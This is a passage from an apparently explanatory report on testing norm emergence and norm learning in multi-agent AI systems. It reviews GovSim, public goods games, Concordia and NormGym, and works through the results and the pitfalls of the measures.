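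The experiment also shows how to infer a norm that is not written in the code. A zap may be a punishment, but agents also zap competitors to get at a berry. Agents take the colour of the berry they last planted and tend to turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent has usually been free-riding on others' work. Vinitsky and colleagues compared how likely agents of each colour were to be zapped, which requires allowing for how common each colour is. If 60 per cent of zaps hit grey agents, and 60 per cent of the agents within range are grey, then being grey makes no difference. If only 20 per cent of them are grey, a grey agent is six times as likely as any other to be zapped, which is much better evidence of a norm against free-riding.

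These norms depended on Vinitsky and colleagues' decision to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the pollution game, rewards rose early and then fell. This may be because agents stop seeing a forbidden behaviour once they have suppressed it, so their classifiers lose what they had learned about the group's reaction to it. Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than those with access to every sanction. A tester who gives all robots a shared record of penalties may therefore overestimate how well they would do in the real warehouse.

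### Building a society from language models

Language-model agents already know how to talk and bargain, so the tester needs no training run. A program sends each agent's model a prompt, reads the reply and updates the simulated world. Four design choices affect what the society does:

- **Persona.** The prompt tells the model who it is and what it wants. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, give each of twelve agents a random tendency to cooperate. If a prompt makes an agent cooperative, its cooperation is no evidence of a norm.
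- **Memory.** The model has no record of earlier rounds unless the program puts one in the prompt. An agent may break an agreement simply because the program left it out.
- **Turn order.** Agents that speak later can react to what earlier speakers said. Muralidharan and colleagues randomise the order in each group's discussion, so that no agent always speaks first.
- **The world.** Either ordinary code or another language model decides what happens when an agent acts. Code applies the same rule every time, but it allows only actions that the programmer foresaw.

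Some designs, such as CRSEC, give agents modules for creating and spreading norms. Testing these designs shows whether the modules work, but not whether the agents would have developed norms without them.

### GovSim and the shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to test whether a group of language-model agents can limit its use of a shared resource. Five agents, all running the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, and the program carries out their choices simultaneously. A mayor then announces every agent's catch, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months.

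The prompt gives each fisherman these rules and the goal of a high long-term income, but doesn't specify how much he ought to take. With *h* tons in the lake, the group can take at most *h*/2 without reducing next month's stock, because 2(*h* − *h*/2) = *h*. When the lake is full, this limit is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent. The same arithmetic applies to two other scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

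Suppose the agents have agreed on 10 tons each, and in the first month one of them takes 30.

| Month | Stock at the start | Sustainable catch per agent | Total catch | Stock after regrowth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 4 × 10 + 30 = 70 | 2 × 30 = 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | the agents ask for 50 and get 20 | 0 |

Only one agent broke the agreement, and only once. The lake's stock collapsed because everyone then complied with a limit that was now too high. With a norm of "a tenth of the current stock each", the stock would have stayed at 60 tons. With a limit of 4 tons each, it would have returned to 100 tons within two months. The tester should therefore record what the agents agreed on as well as whether they kept to it.

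GovSim's measures describe the outcome for the group:

- survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve;
- gain is the total that an agent collects;
- efficiency is the group's catch as a share of the sustainable maximum, 12 × 50 = 600 tons;
- equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality;
- over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable threshold.

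The run in the table lasts three months and yields 140 tons, so its efficiency is 23 per cent. Over-usage is a poor measure of compliance because the published formula compares each agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. An agent that took 30 tons from a full lake, three times its fair share, would not count as overusing it.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios:

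| Model | Survival rate (%) | Survival time (months) | Efficiency (%) | Equality (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 9.3 | 55.0 | 94.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7 | 6.9 | 48.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0 | 6.6 | 52.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0 | 4.5 | 30.3 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 26.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0 | 1.0 | 16.7 | 91.0 |

The other models in the main comparison never lasted twelve months either. The measures have to be read together. Claude 3 Haiku's agents scored high on equality because they shared the catch almost evenly, but they emptied the lake in the first month.

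Without discussion, agents run by the more successful models overused the resource by about 22 per cent more. Models that had to choose a catch outside the group picked a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. But the agents rarely used discussion to enforce anything. GPT-4-turbo sorted their remarks into types and put only about 1 per cent in the category that contains punishments and excuses. A human rater agreed with its more detailed labels on 72 of 100 remarks, so the 1 per cent figure is uncertain.

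Piatti and colleagues also added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. This extended survival by four months on average. They interpret the result as a benefit of "universalization", the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also supplies the sustainable amount, so it may have worked mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate it. A control group that received the amount without the reference to everyone would help separate the two explanations.

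In a further test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a greedy newcomer with no knowledge of their history joined them. Equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 per cent and the average gain from 66.0 to 34.8 units. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, but this is a drop from eight to five surviving runs out of fifteen, which could easily be due to chance. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

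### Results with newer models

GPT-5 and some other newer models have played a related game. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent more power than the rest, as a king over peasants who share the same pool of money. The older GPT-4o was the only model whose groups lasted all twelve rounds:

| Model | Average survival (rounds) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 |
| o3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 |
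| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |

In one of the successful runs, the king took nothing in the first round to let the pool grow and show the peasants his restraint. They responded by withdrawing a moderate 12 dollars each. Groups of o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini agents mostly failed in a different way, by not planning over many rounds and by assuming the worst about the ruler. This assumption might be sensible with a hostile king, but here the king and the peasants all ran on the same model.

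All these models have successors, and the game differs from GovSim, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. But these figures do show that a tester can't assume a more capable model will cooperate better.

### Adding sanctions

Agents in GovSim can complain about a greedy neighbour but cannot fine it. Experiments on sanctions often use a public goods game instead. In the version by Muralidharan and colleagues, each agent in a group of four has 10 points and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 16 points. If only one keeps its 10 points, it ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each.

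Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to the agent that gave it, so keeping all 10 is worth 6 points more than contributing them, whatever the others do. If free-riders are certain to be fined, a fine of more than 6 points removes the incentive to keep the points. If the group catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 12. But punishing usually costs the punisher something too, so each agent would prefer to leave it to someone else.

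Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language-model agents this problem. Their agents play repeatedly and choose between an institution without sanctions and one where they can spend their own points to reward or punish others. Some models sustained high cooperation, some fluctuated, some gradually cooperated less, and others kept to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had particular trouble cooperating, while some conventional models did well. This resembles the pattern in the game with a king, although both experiments used models that are now old.

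Letting agents choose their institution shows whether they choose sanctions, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of sanctions, because the agents that choose them may be the ones that would have contributed anyway. A tester can measure the effect by assigning groups to the two institutions at random and keeping the model, prompts and payoffs the same.

### Concordia and open-ended actions

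In GovSim and the public goods game, agents can only choose a number and talk. Concordia, a software library released by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, lets agents describe in ordinary language any action they want to try. A "game master", usually also a language model, decides whether the action is possible and what follows from it. For example, a fisherman could offer to repair a neighbour's boat if the neighbour agrees to catch less, or could cut a greedy neighbour's nets.

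This freedom lets agents invent sanctions the tester never thought of, but the game master might allow net-cutting in one run and refuse it in the next, or leave out the damage a few rounds later. A tester who compares two groups could then mistake inconsistent rulings for a difference between the agents. Testers can reduce this risk by tracking quantities such as the fish stock in ordinary code and checking a sample of the game master's rulings by hand.

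A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference used Concordia much as Melting Pot is used. Participants submitted agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. The published analysis, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), found that the agents fell well short of cooperating reliably, particularly in scenarios that required persuasion or norm enforcement.

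### What the model has already read

Language models bring knowledge from their training data into a test. Overfishing and overgrazing are textbook examples of the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. GovSim's prompts and code have also been public since 2024, so a newer model may have seen that five fishermen should take 10 tons each. Agents that repeat this answer will appear to have worked out a norm together.

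Changing the numbers is a simple check. If the remaining fish multiply by 1.5 instead of 2, the group can take only 33 tons from a full lake without shrinking the stock, or 6 whole tons each. Agents that still take 10 tons each will reduce the stock from 100 tons to 75 and then to about 37, and in the third month they will ask for more fish than there are. The tester can also change the story. Piatti and colleagues found that models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, even though the arithmetic was the same. They suggest that the fishing story has fewer variables. The models could also be more familiar with fishing, and results from the three scenarios aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

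Whether a model's prior knowledge of a norm spoils a test depends on the test's purpose. If a shop wants to know whether its robot will keep its place in a queue, it doesn't matter that the model read about queues in training. But that knowledge means queueing can't be used to test whether the robot can learn an unfamiliar norm. The five norms in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, such as knocking before entering, have this limitation, while *NormGym* avoids it by using hidden, arbitrary norms. Agents in Melting Pot start with no knowledge from text, but their developers could still spoil the test by training them with the published background agents.

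### Choosing a testbed

Learning agents take a lot of computation to train but little to rerun. In Agapiou and colleagues' benchmark, each agent trained for a billion steps, and they repeated the training three times for each substrate. Language-model agents need no training for the simulation, but every run costs money. A full GovSim run used about 680,000 tokens (pieces of text) of input and 124,000 of output. At April 2024 prices, this cost 30 cents with Claude 3 Haiku, 5 dollars with GPT-4o and 30 dollars with GPT-4. The fifteen GPT-4o runs in the main comparison would have cost up to 75 dollars.

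*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested nine frontier models in 38 games. Because these models cost 10 to 30 times more per trial than the others, it ran only one trial for each combination of model, game and opponent. This covers many situations but doesn't show how much a model's behaviour varies when the same situation is repeated.

A tester can store a trained network and test the same agent years later. Comparisons between training methods are less stable. Of three algorithms tested in the 2021 version of Melting Pot, V-MPO ranked first and A3C last. A year later, a revised A3C ranked first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component for rescaling rewards, which V-MPO had already used in 2021.

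The provider of a closed language model can withdraw the version a study used, and cooperation differs between generations of models. Piatti and colleagues therefore list the exact version of each model and publish their code for GovSim. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) builds on that code. Open-weight models are a better choice for a test that has to be repeatable, because anyone can download and keep the model files.

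| Testbed | What the tester can control | Main cost | After a model update | Exposure in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melting Pot | map, rewards, behaviour of the background agents | training | stored agents stay the same | low, if developers keep to the rules |
| GovSim | regrowth, group size, communication, newcomers | model calls in every run | repeat all runs | high for the standard scenarios |
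| Public goods game with sanctions | payoffs, fines, choice of institution | model calls, but little text per round | repeat all runs | high, as the game is well known |
| Concordia | story, personas, partners, rules of the game master | model calls for the agents and the game master | repeat all runs, and recheck the game master | depends on the story |

Melting Pot's method is the most useful for robots that learn from rewards. The tester would replace its berry fields with a substrate that models the aisle, train the robots there, and then add background robots that overstay or come from another company.

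GovSim is suited to testing whether language-model agents can agree on a limit and keep to it. It is also easy to modify. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, varies the number of agents and connects them in chains, stars or trees instead of letting them all talk to each other. For testing how large a fine needs to be, a public goods game takes less compute and its payoffs are easier to calculate. Concordia is worth the extra compute and uncertainty when the tester can't list in advance what agents might do to one another, for example when they may offer favours or make threats to get into the aisle first.

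## Testing whether a newcomer can learn an unwritten norm

A newcomer has to learn a group's unwritten norms from what its members do and what they punish. As with the shop robot in its queue, a familiar norm can't test this learning, because the newcomer may only be recalling a norm from its language model's training data.

One remedy is to run the test with opposite norms. In one simulated warehouse the robots pass each other on the left, and in another they pass on the right. A newcomer with a fixed habit will be right in only one of them, so it can't score above 50 per cent overall. An arbitrary norm makes guessing even harder. If every robot has to drive over one particular floor tile before it charges, and the floor has a hundred tiles, a newcomer that guesses will almost always be wrong. Köster and colleagues used an arbitrary norm in their experiments, a taboo on a harmless berry.

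Using arbitrary norms does not solve the norm bootstrapping problem, which is that the experimenter already knows the norm the agent has to find. The experimenter can unintentionally build this knowledge into the list of possible actions, the wording of a prompt or the design of the learning method. In some of the game-theoretic simulations that Balke and colleagues survey, agents choose from a few actions by learning from successful agents. The norm is already among those actions, so an agent never has to work out which features of behaviour matter. One way to avoid this is to let people bring their own norms, as in the virtual-park scenario.

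### A hidden norm in a simulated café

*NormGym* uses 50 arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, where five to nine background agents already follow one of these norms. Every agent has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and at each step it moves one cell or waits. An agent's shirt is orange, green or blue, depending on which of three social groups it belongs to.

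| Family | Number of norms | Example | What decides whether a move is allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 12 | nobody may leave by the left door | the cell the agent enters |
| Procedure | 11 | nobody may move on two turns in a row | the clock or the agent's own past moves |
| Coordination | 16 | the queue goes one step right from the counter, then straight back | where the other agents stand |
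| Allocation | 11 | orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | the agent's group, or who already has a place |

Many of the norms have an opposite in the same family, such as clockwise and anticlockwise circulation, or moving only on even turns and moving only on odd turns.

In the formal model, the state *s* records everything on the grid, and the norm *n* is fixed. For each agent's move, *w* is 1 if *n* permits the move and 0 if it doesn't, and the sanction is 1 − *w*. The newcomer sees the state, everyone's actions and everyone's sanctions, but not *n*. The rules that determine the next state don't involve *n*, so a forbidden door opens like any other, and the newcomer can't discover the norm by finding out what is physically possible.

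The newcomer gains 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for each step, 5 for each collision and 20 for each violation. If it takes fifty extra steps to avoid a forbidden door, it loses 5 points instead of 20, so an agent that knows the norm always has a reason to comply.

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. One background agent ignores the norm when planning its route, so the newcomer can see another agent break it. A red cross marks each violator for one step. After every step, the language model records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. If the newcomer finishes its task early, another copy enters with the same memory.

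The model's last guess then stays fixed for six test runs. Three are in the café, with new starting positions and goals, and three are in another layout, such as a bank or a library. The benchmark has 300 test runs in all. Each ends when the newcomer has reached both goals or after 100 steps.

The tests are hard to pass by accident, because the shortest path always breaks the norm. If the norm forbids the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is close to that door. If only one agent may be in a certain area, a background agent stands there until the newcomer reaches its edge. A route planner that ignored the norm finished every task but broke the norm every time.

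Counting violations alone would reward a newcomer that never moves. The main measure is therefore joint success, the share of runs in which the newcomer reaches both goals without a single violation. Results from deep Q-networks, a neural-network form of Q-learning that the researchers trained separately for each norm, show why this measure is needed. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version completed all its café tasks, but its joint success was 6.7 per cent. With the penalties, joint success rose only to 8.0 per cent, while task success (the average share of goals reached) fell to 10.7 per cent. The network waited on 55 per cent of its steps, and in about a fifth of the runs it waited the whole time.

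### Learning the norm and applying it

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café (%) | Joint success in a new layout (%) | Task success in the café (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
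| Best human performance on each of 25 norms | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol help separate failures to learn the norm from failures to apply it. With the norm in its prompt, the model still failed in 9.3 per cent of the café runs, so it sometimes misapplied a norm it knew. When it had to discover the norm, its failure rate rose by 46.7 percentage points to 56.0 per cent. If it applied learned norms as well as stated ones, and never succeeded without learning the norm, it must have learned the norm in about 49 per cent of runs (44.0 / 90.7). The researchers did not test Claude Opus 5 with the norm in its prompt, so its 55.3 per cent can't be divided in the same way.

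Claude Opus 5's lead also depends on the mix of norms. Nearly a third of the norms are about queues, and on those it succeeded in 66.7 per cent of the café runs, against 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the other three families of norms combined, GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with 56 successes in 102 runs against Claude Opus 5's 51, so a tester whose robots never queue would draw a different conclusion. Each norm's three café runs also share one learned guess, which affects the confidence intervals around these scores.

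The human figure in the table is based on the best performance on each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people attempted each one. If each person independently had a 41 per cent chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four people would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The result shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5.

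Joint success can also overstate what a newcomer has learned. Suppose the norm forbids moving on two turns in a row, and the newcomer wrongly concludes that it may move only on even turns. It will never break the real norm, and will probably finish in time. Likewise, a newcomer that thinks everyone must leave by the right door will comply with a ban on the left door. To detect these errors, a tester can add runs in which following the stricter rule hinders the newcomer, for example by blocking the right door.

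### Whose mistakes the newcomer learns from

The written guesses show when learning happens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the guesses of all seven language models at every step, 70,000 in total. The scores ran from 1 (unrelated to the norm) to 7 (the same rule in other words). The stronger models improved quickly in the first 50 steps, then stopped improving well short of a perfect score, even though they kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

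Thirty people checked a sample of the judge's scores. They agreed with 70 per cent and disagreed with 14 per cent, but they saw each score and the judge's reasons before answering, which may have made them more likely to agree. The judge was also one of the tested models, so it graded its own guesses.

A newcomer's guess improved most after its own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep at least a certain distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents break this imagined rule 173 times without being sanctioned, but it kept believing in it until it received a sanction itself at step 96. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

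The set-up may have contributed to this difference. The published prompts describe the newcomer's own violation in a sentence, and the memory keeps up to five of its older violations. Another agent's violation appears only as a red cross in the picture and disappears a step later. Reporting everyone's violations in the same words would show how much of the difference comes from the model. Memory limits are a less convincing explanation for the 173 ignored moves. These moves came at about three per step, so a memory of ten steps would have covered about thirty.

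Training did little to make newcomers learn from others, even though it improved the skills they practised. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The model practised picking the right norm from a list, choosing a permitted action, or judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. It got better at each exercise, and its accuracy at judging moves, for example, rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent.

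In the full café test, however, training on judgement alone left joint success at zero. Training on actions and judgements together gave the best result, but that was only seven successes in 51 runs (13.7 per cent). The trained models still hardly changed their guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

### A debate with a hidden rule

In the environment Wynn and colleagues built for *Reading the Room*, a newcomer and two background agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions over several rounds. The 48 norms concern how agents write, and include using a star symbol, writing exactly three paragraphs, and replacing "a" with the invented word "velmish". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the background agents share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise they reply "No response." without explaining why.

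The newcomer is a small model, Gemma-3 4B, which gets more questions right when the other agents share their reasoning. It mostly watches the background agents at first and takes part increasingly often over 50 questions. A newcomer with only a memory of the last ten discussions rarely found the norm and answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem in this set-up.

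Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They compared four versions:

- **Direct Edit** shows the model past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them. It did best on average, with 61 per cent of messages following the norm.
- **Infer + Edit** first asks the model to describe the norm, then to apply the description. Success depended heavily on the model, from 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B to 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B.
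- **Contrastive** also uses the newcomer's refused messages and looks for what they lacked. It learned some norms very well and others not at all.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each background agent believes the norm to be. It did especially well with symbols.

Some of these gains may come from hints in the modules' prompts rather than from the way the modules reason. The memory-only newcomer's prompt includes an instruction to restore the dialogue if others won't engage, but it never mentions a norm. Three of the modules' prompts mention a hidden norm or criterion to find, and the fourth includes an instruction to match the others' messages. Adding the sentence "this group has an unwritten rule" to the memory-only prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from that information.

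The prompts are also an example of the norm bootstrapping problem. The Theory of Mind module's prompt instructs the model to look for small tokens, symbols and formatting, and to ignore differences in length. This hint is useful for a norm about stars, but it leads the model away from two of the 48 norms, which limit messages to fewer than 30 or 50 words. A real newcomer also wouldn't have the hint.

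Success varied widely, even between norms that look equally hard. Messages followed norms about inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61 per cent of the time, but followed norms that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. When the norm was to begin messages with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B did so 62 per cent of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2 per cent of the time for "zorbax". A test with only one of these words would have suggested that the module works fairly well or hardly at all, depending on the word.

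### Copying harmless habits

In a real group, people do many things that nobody requires. Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents harmless habits, such as using a star symbol when the norm was to use a lightning bolt. The newcomer would never be refused for leaving out the star. But the better a module followed the norm, the more it tended to copy such habits, and many modules copied them more often than they followed the norm. One written guess at the norm correctly included the lightning bolt, but also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required.

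This evidence is weakest for Direct Edit, because its instructions call for messages that match the others. Copying everything can also be a sensible strategy for an agent that doesn't know which feature matters, since an extra star does no harm but leaving out the right symbol means losing everyone's help.

A further experiment therefore gave the newcomer a reason not to copy. The newcomer had at most 200 words, and the background agents had long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and the module knew about the limit. With Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying, unlike young children, who copy pointless actions less when doing so has a downside. A direct count of the copied habits would be stronger evidence than the fall in the other two measures.

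The check in *NormGym* seems to suggest the opposite. It used eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit. Depending on the norm, they all left by the same door or paused after every move. The model stayed perfect on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the two that forbid a door. In one of those cases, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses and missed the ban on the door.

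| | Check in *NormGym* | Debate of Wynn and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested system | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma-3 4B with an editing module |
| Norms | eight that the model had already mastered | drawn from a list on which success varied widely |
| Who has the habit | every background agent | individual background agents |
| Feedback | a red cross on the forbidden move | refusal of a whole message |
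| What counts as an error | a violation or an unfinished task | copying any of the habits |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the stronger model, and it has easier norms to learn and more precise feedback. A red cross marks one move as wrong, whereas a refused message may contain a hundred words, any of which could be the problem. But GPT-5.6 Sol is at a disadvantage when every background agent has the habit, because no agent in the group shows that the habit is optional.

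The last row of the table suggests the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In the café, a newcomer that copied every pause would still count as a success if it reached the exit within 100 steps, so six perfect scores don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the habit.

In the main test, 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final written guesses were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one run, the model described the queue correctly but added areas to avoid and a route to the exit. Joint success counts such additions as errors only if they lead to a violation or stop the newcomer from finishing.

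A tester could settle the question by running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate and counting copied habits in both environments. The tester would also need a baseline from runs in which no background agent has the habit, since a newcomer may use a word like "side" anyway.

### Norms that no newcomer could recognise

A newcomer may also fail because the evidence doesn't identify the norm. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, consider a newcomer that sees only part of the system and knows a list of possible sets of norms, one of which is active. They prove that in some systems nothing the newcomer does can reveal which set is active.

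A simple example illustrates their proof. A supplier makes one item at a time for three customers, A, B and C, and a newcomer, N. All four place an order at the start, and each orders again as soon as it receives an item. One norm requires the supplier to serve customers in a fixed rotation, and the other requires it to serve whoever has waited longest. If the first orders go into the queue alphabetically, both norms produce the order A, B, C, N, repeated forever, so N cannot find out which norm applies however long it watches.

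The outcome changes if N may cancel its order and place it again. If N does this after A's delivery and again after B's, A's second order goes ahead of N's in the queue, so the supplier serves A, B, C, A. In the rotation, the supplier still serves A, B, C, N. N can therefore tell the norms apart, but only if it cancels and reorders. Huang and colleagues also show that changing the rotation to skip every other customer lets N tell the two norms apart whatever it does.

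Before running any agent, a tester can therefore check whether every newcomer will eventually recognise the norm, however it behaves, and, if not, whether some way of behaving would reveal it. Huang and colleagues show that the first check can be done in time polynomial in the size of the system and the list of candidate norms. The second is PSPACE-complete, like the check on combinations of monitors. Both checks need a complete model of the system, so they are more practical for a small grid than for a conversation.

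In their model, agents cannot break norms, so a newcomer can't learn from sanctions. Sanctions can distinguish some norms that otherwise look identical, but only if an agent does something that one norm forbids and the other allows. If every café agent happens to move on even turns, a ban on moving twice in a row looks the same as a ban on moving on odd turns. A newcomer can tell them apart by waiting an extra turn, then moving on an odd turn and seeing whether it receives a red cross. This risks a penalty of 20 points, so a newcomer that avoids every possible penalty may never learn the norm.

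A tester should know that a norm can be learned before blaming a newcomer for failing to learn it. A planner that is given the norm at the start completes every café run without a violation, but this shows only that agents can follow the norms, not that they can learn them from 200 steps of evidence. The human results are evidence that most of the 25 norms people tried can be learned this way, but nobody tried the other 25.

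### Changing norms and unreliable sanctions

In the café, the norm stays the same for all 200 steps. The stronger models' guesses stopped improving after about 50 steps, so a norm that changed at step 100 would be a useful test. A newcomer that had stopped revising its guess would start receiving sanctions, and the tester could measure how long it took to recover. Some runs should have no norm. The newcomer reads in its prompt that "a social norm may apply" and that a red cross marks a violation, so it might invent a norm simply because it expects to find one.

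Sanctions in the café are also unusually informative. Every violation immediately brings a red cross in full view, and no compliant move does. A newcomer that sees a move go without a cross once can therefore rule out any norm that forbids it. If the group missed half of all violations, the newcomer would need to see the move go without a cross seven times in a row before the chance that the group had missed a violation each time fell below 1 per cent. A tester can make the simulation more realistic by dropping some crosses, delaying others by a few steps, or giving a few to agents that did nothing wrong.

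The scripted background agents don't explain the norm, forgive a beginner, adapt to the newcomer or disagree about what the norm is. The environment applies the sanctions, so the agents never have to decide whether enforcement is worth the effort. The debate's background agents are language models, but they all know the norm and must refuse any message that breaks it. Neither environment tests whether a newcomer that has learned the norm will help enforce it when the next newcomer arrives.

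## Testing whether a population has a norm

In the tests of newcomers, the experimenters knew the group had a norm because they had put it there. If agents start without one, testers have to find out whether a norm has formed. They usually measure the share of agents that behave alike, and count a norm as having emerged once this share passes a threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose nobody has told the warehouse robots who goes first at the aisle. They learn from rewards, and after a while robots without a load begin to give way to robots with one. An invented run might develop like this:

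| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robots that give way | 2 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Share (%) | 10 | 25 | 40 | 65 | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |

The thresholds that Balke and colleagues report, from 35 to 100 per cent, give different results for this run. At 35 per cent, the norm has emerged by step 3,000. At 90 per cent, it emerges at step 6,000, has disappeared by step 7,000 and is back at step 8,000. The pandemic simulation's rule is "more than 90 per cent", which here requires at least nineteen of the twenty robots to give way. Under that rule, the norm never emerges.

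A tester should therefore fix the threshold, and how long the share has to stay above it, before the run. The threshold also has to be higher than the share that chance would produce. If robots can pass each other on the left or the right, the more popular side always has at least half of them, so a tester using a 35 per cent threshold would find a norm before any robot had learned anything.

It also matters whether the tester counts the agents that follow a norm or those that have accepted it. Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that studies of implicit norms count the agents that follow a strategy whenever the situation arises, while an agent adopts an explicit norm by deciding to accept it, sometimes before it has had a chance to act on it. A robot that has accepted the rule but never met a loaded robot would be included only in the second count.

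### Why shared behaviour is not enough

Even if all twenty robots give way, they may do so for different reasons. Some may copy the robot in front. Others may have learned that going first gets them stuck behind the shelves while a loaded robot manoeuvres, so waiting is quicker whatever the others do. Or the robots may expect one another to give way and block any robot that doesn't. Similarly, in GovSim, the survival of the lake's fish stock doesn't show why the agents limited their catch.

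A robot's reason for giving way affects whether it will continue when conditions change. If the manager moves the shelves so that waiting no longer saves time, the robots that waited for their own benefit will stop giving way. The imitators will do whatever the robots they copy do. Robots that expect others to block them if they don't give way will still have a reason to do so.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms helps to separate these cases. As Muralidharan and colleagues summarise it, a norm exists when the members of a group act in a certain way and hold two kinds of belief about it. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others usually do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what one ought to do, and they create social pressure not to deviate. Either can exist without the other. Most people expect strangers to carry a phone, but few think strangers ought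 to. Most people think one should answer letters promptly, without expecting that everyone will.

### Asking agents what they expect

Muralidharan and colleagues measured both kinds of expectation in their public goods game. Twelve agents play 20 rounds in groups of four, and in each round every agent has 10 points to keep or contribute. Each contributed point returns only 0.4 points to its giver, but because the game is repeated, an agent might still contribute to earn better treatment later.

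At the end of the round, each agent privately reports the contribution it believes is typical and the one it believes is socially acceptable, both from 0 to 10. It can leave the second answer blank. The second answer simplifies the idea of a normative expectation, because the agent doesn't report what it thinks the others expect of it.

The experiment had five conditions:

| Condition | Question about expectations | Group discussion | Partner choice |
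| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare game | no | no | no |
| Question only | yes | no | no |
| Question and discussion | yes | yes | no |
| Question and partner choice | yes | no | yes |
| All three | yes | yes | yes |

Muralidharan and colleagues ran each condition ten times with each of four small models, for a total of 200 runs. Their statistical tests account for the influence that agents in the same run have on one another. In an appendix, they also added discussion and partner choice to the bare game, without the question. The table shows how many points each addition changed the average contribution by. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

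| Addition | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question, to the bare game | +0.58* | +1.02* | +1.39* | +0.93* |
| Discussion, to the question | +0.96 | −0.07 | −1.03* | −0.60 |
| Partner choice, to the question | +0.74* | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Discussion, to the bare game | +2.33* | +1.71* | +0.69* | +0.41 |
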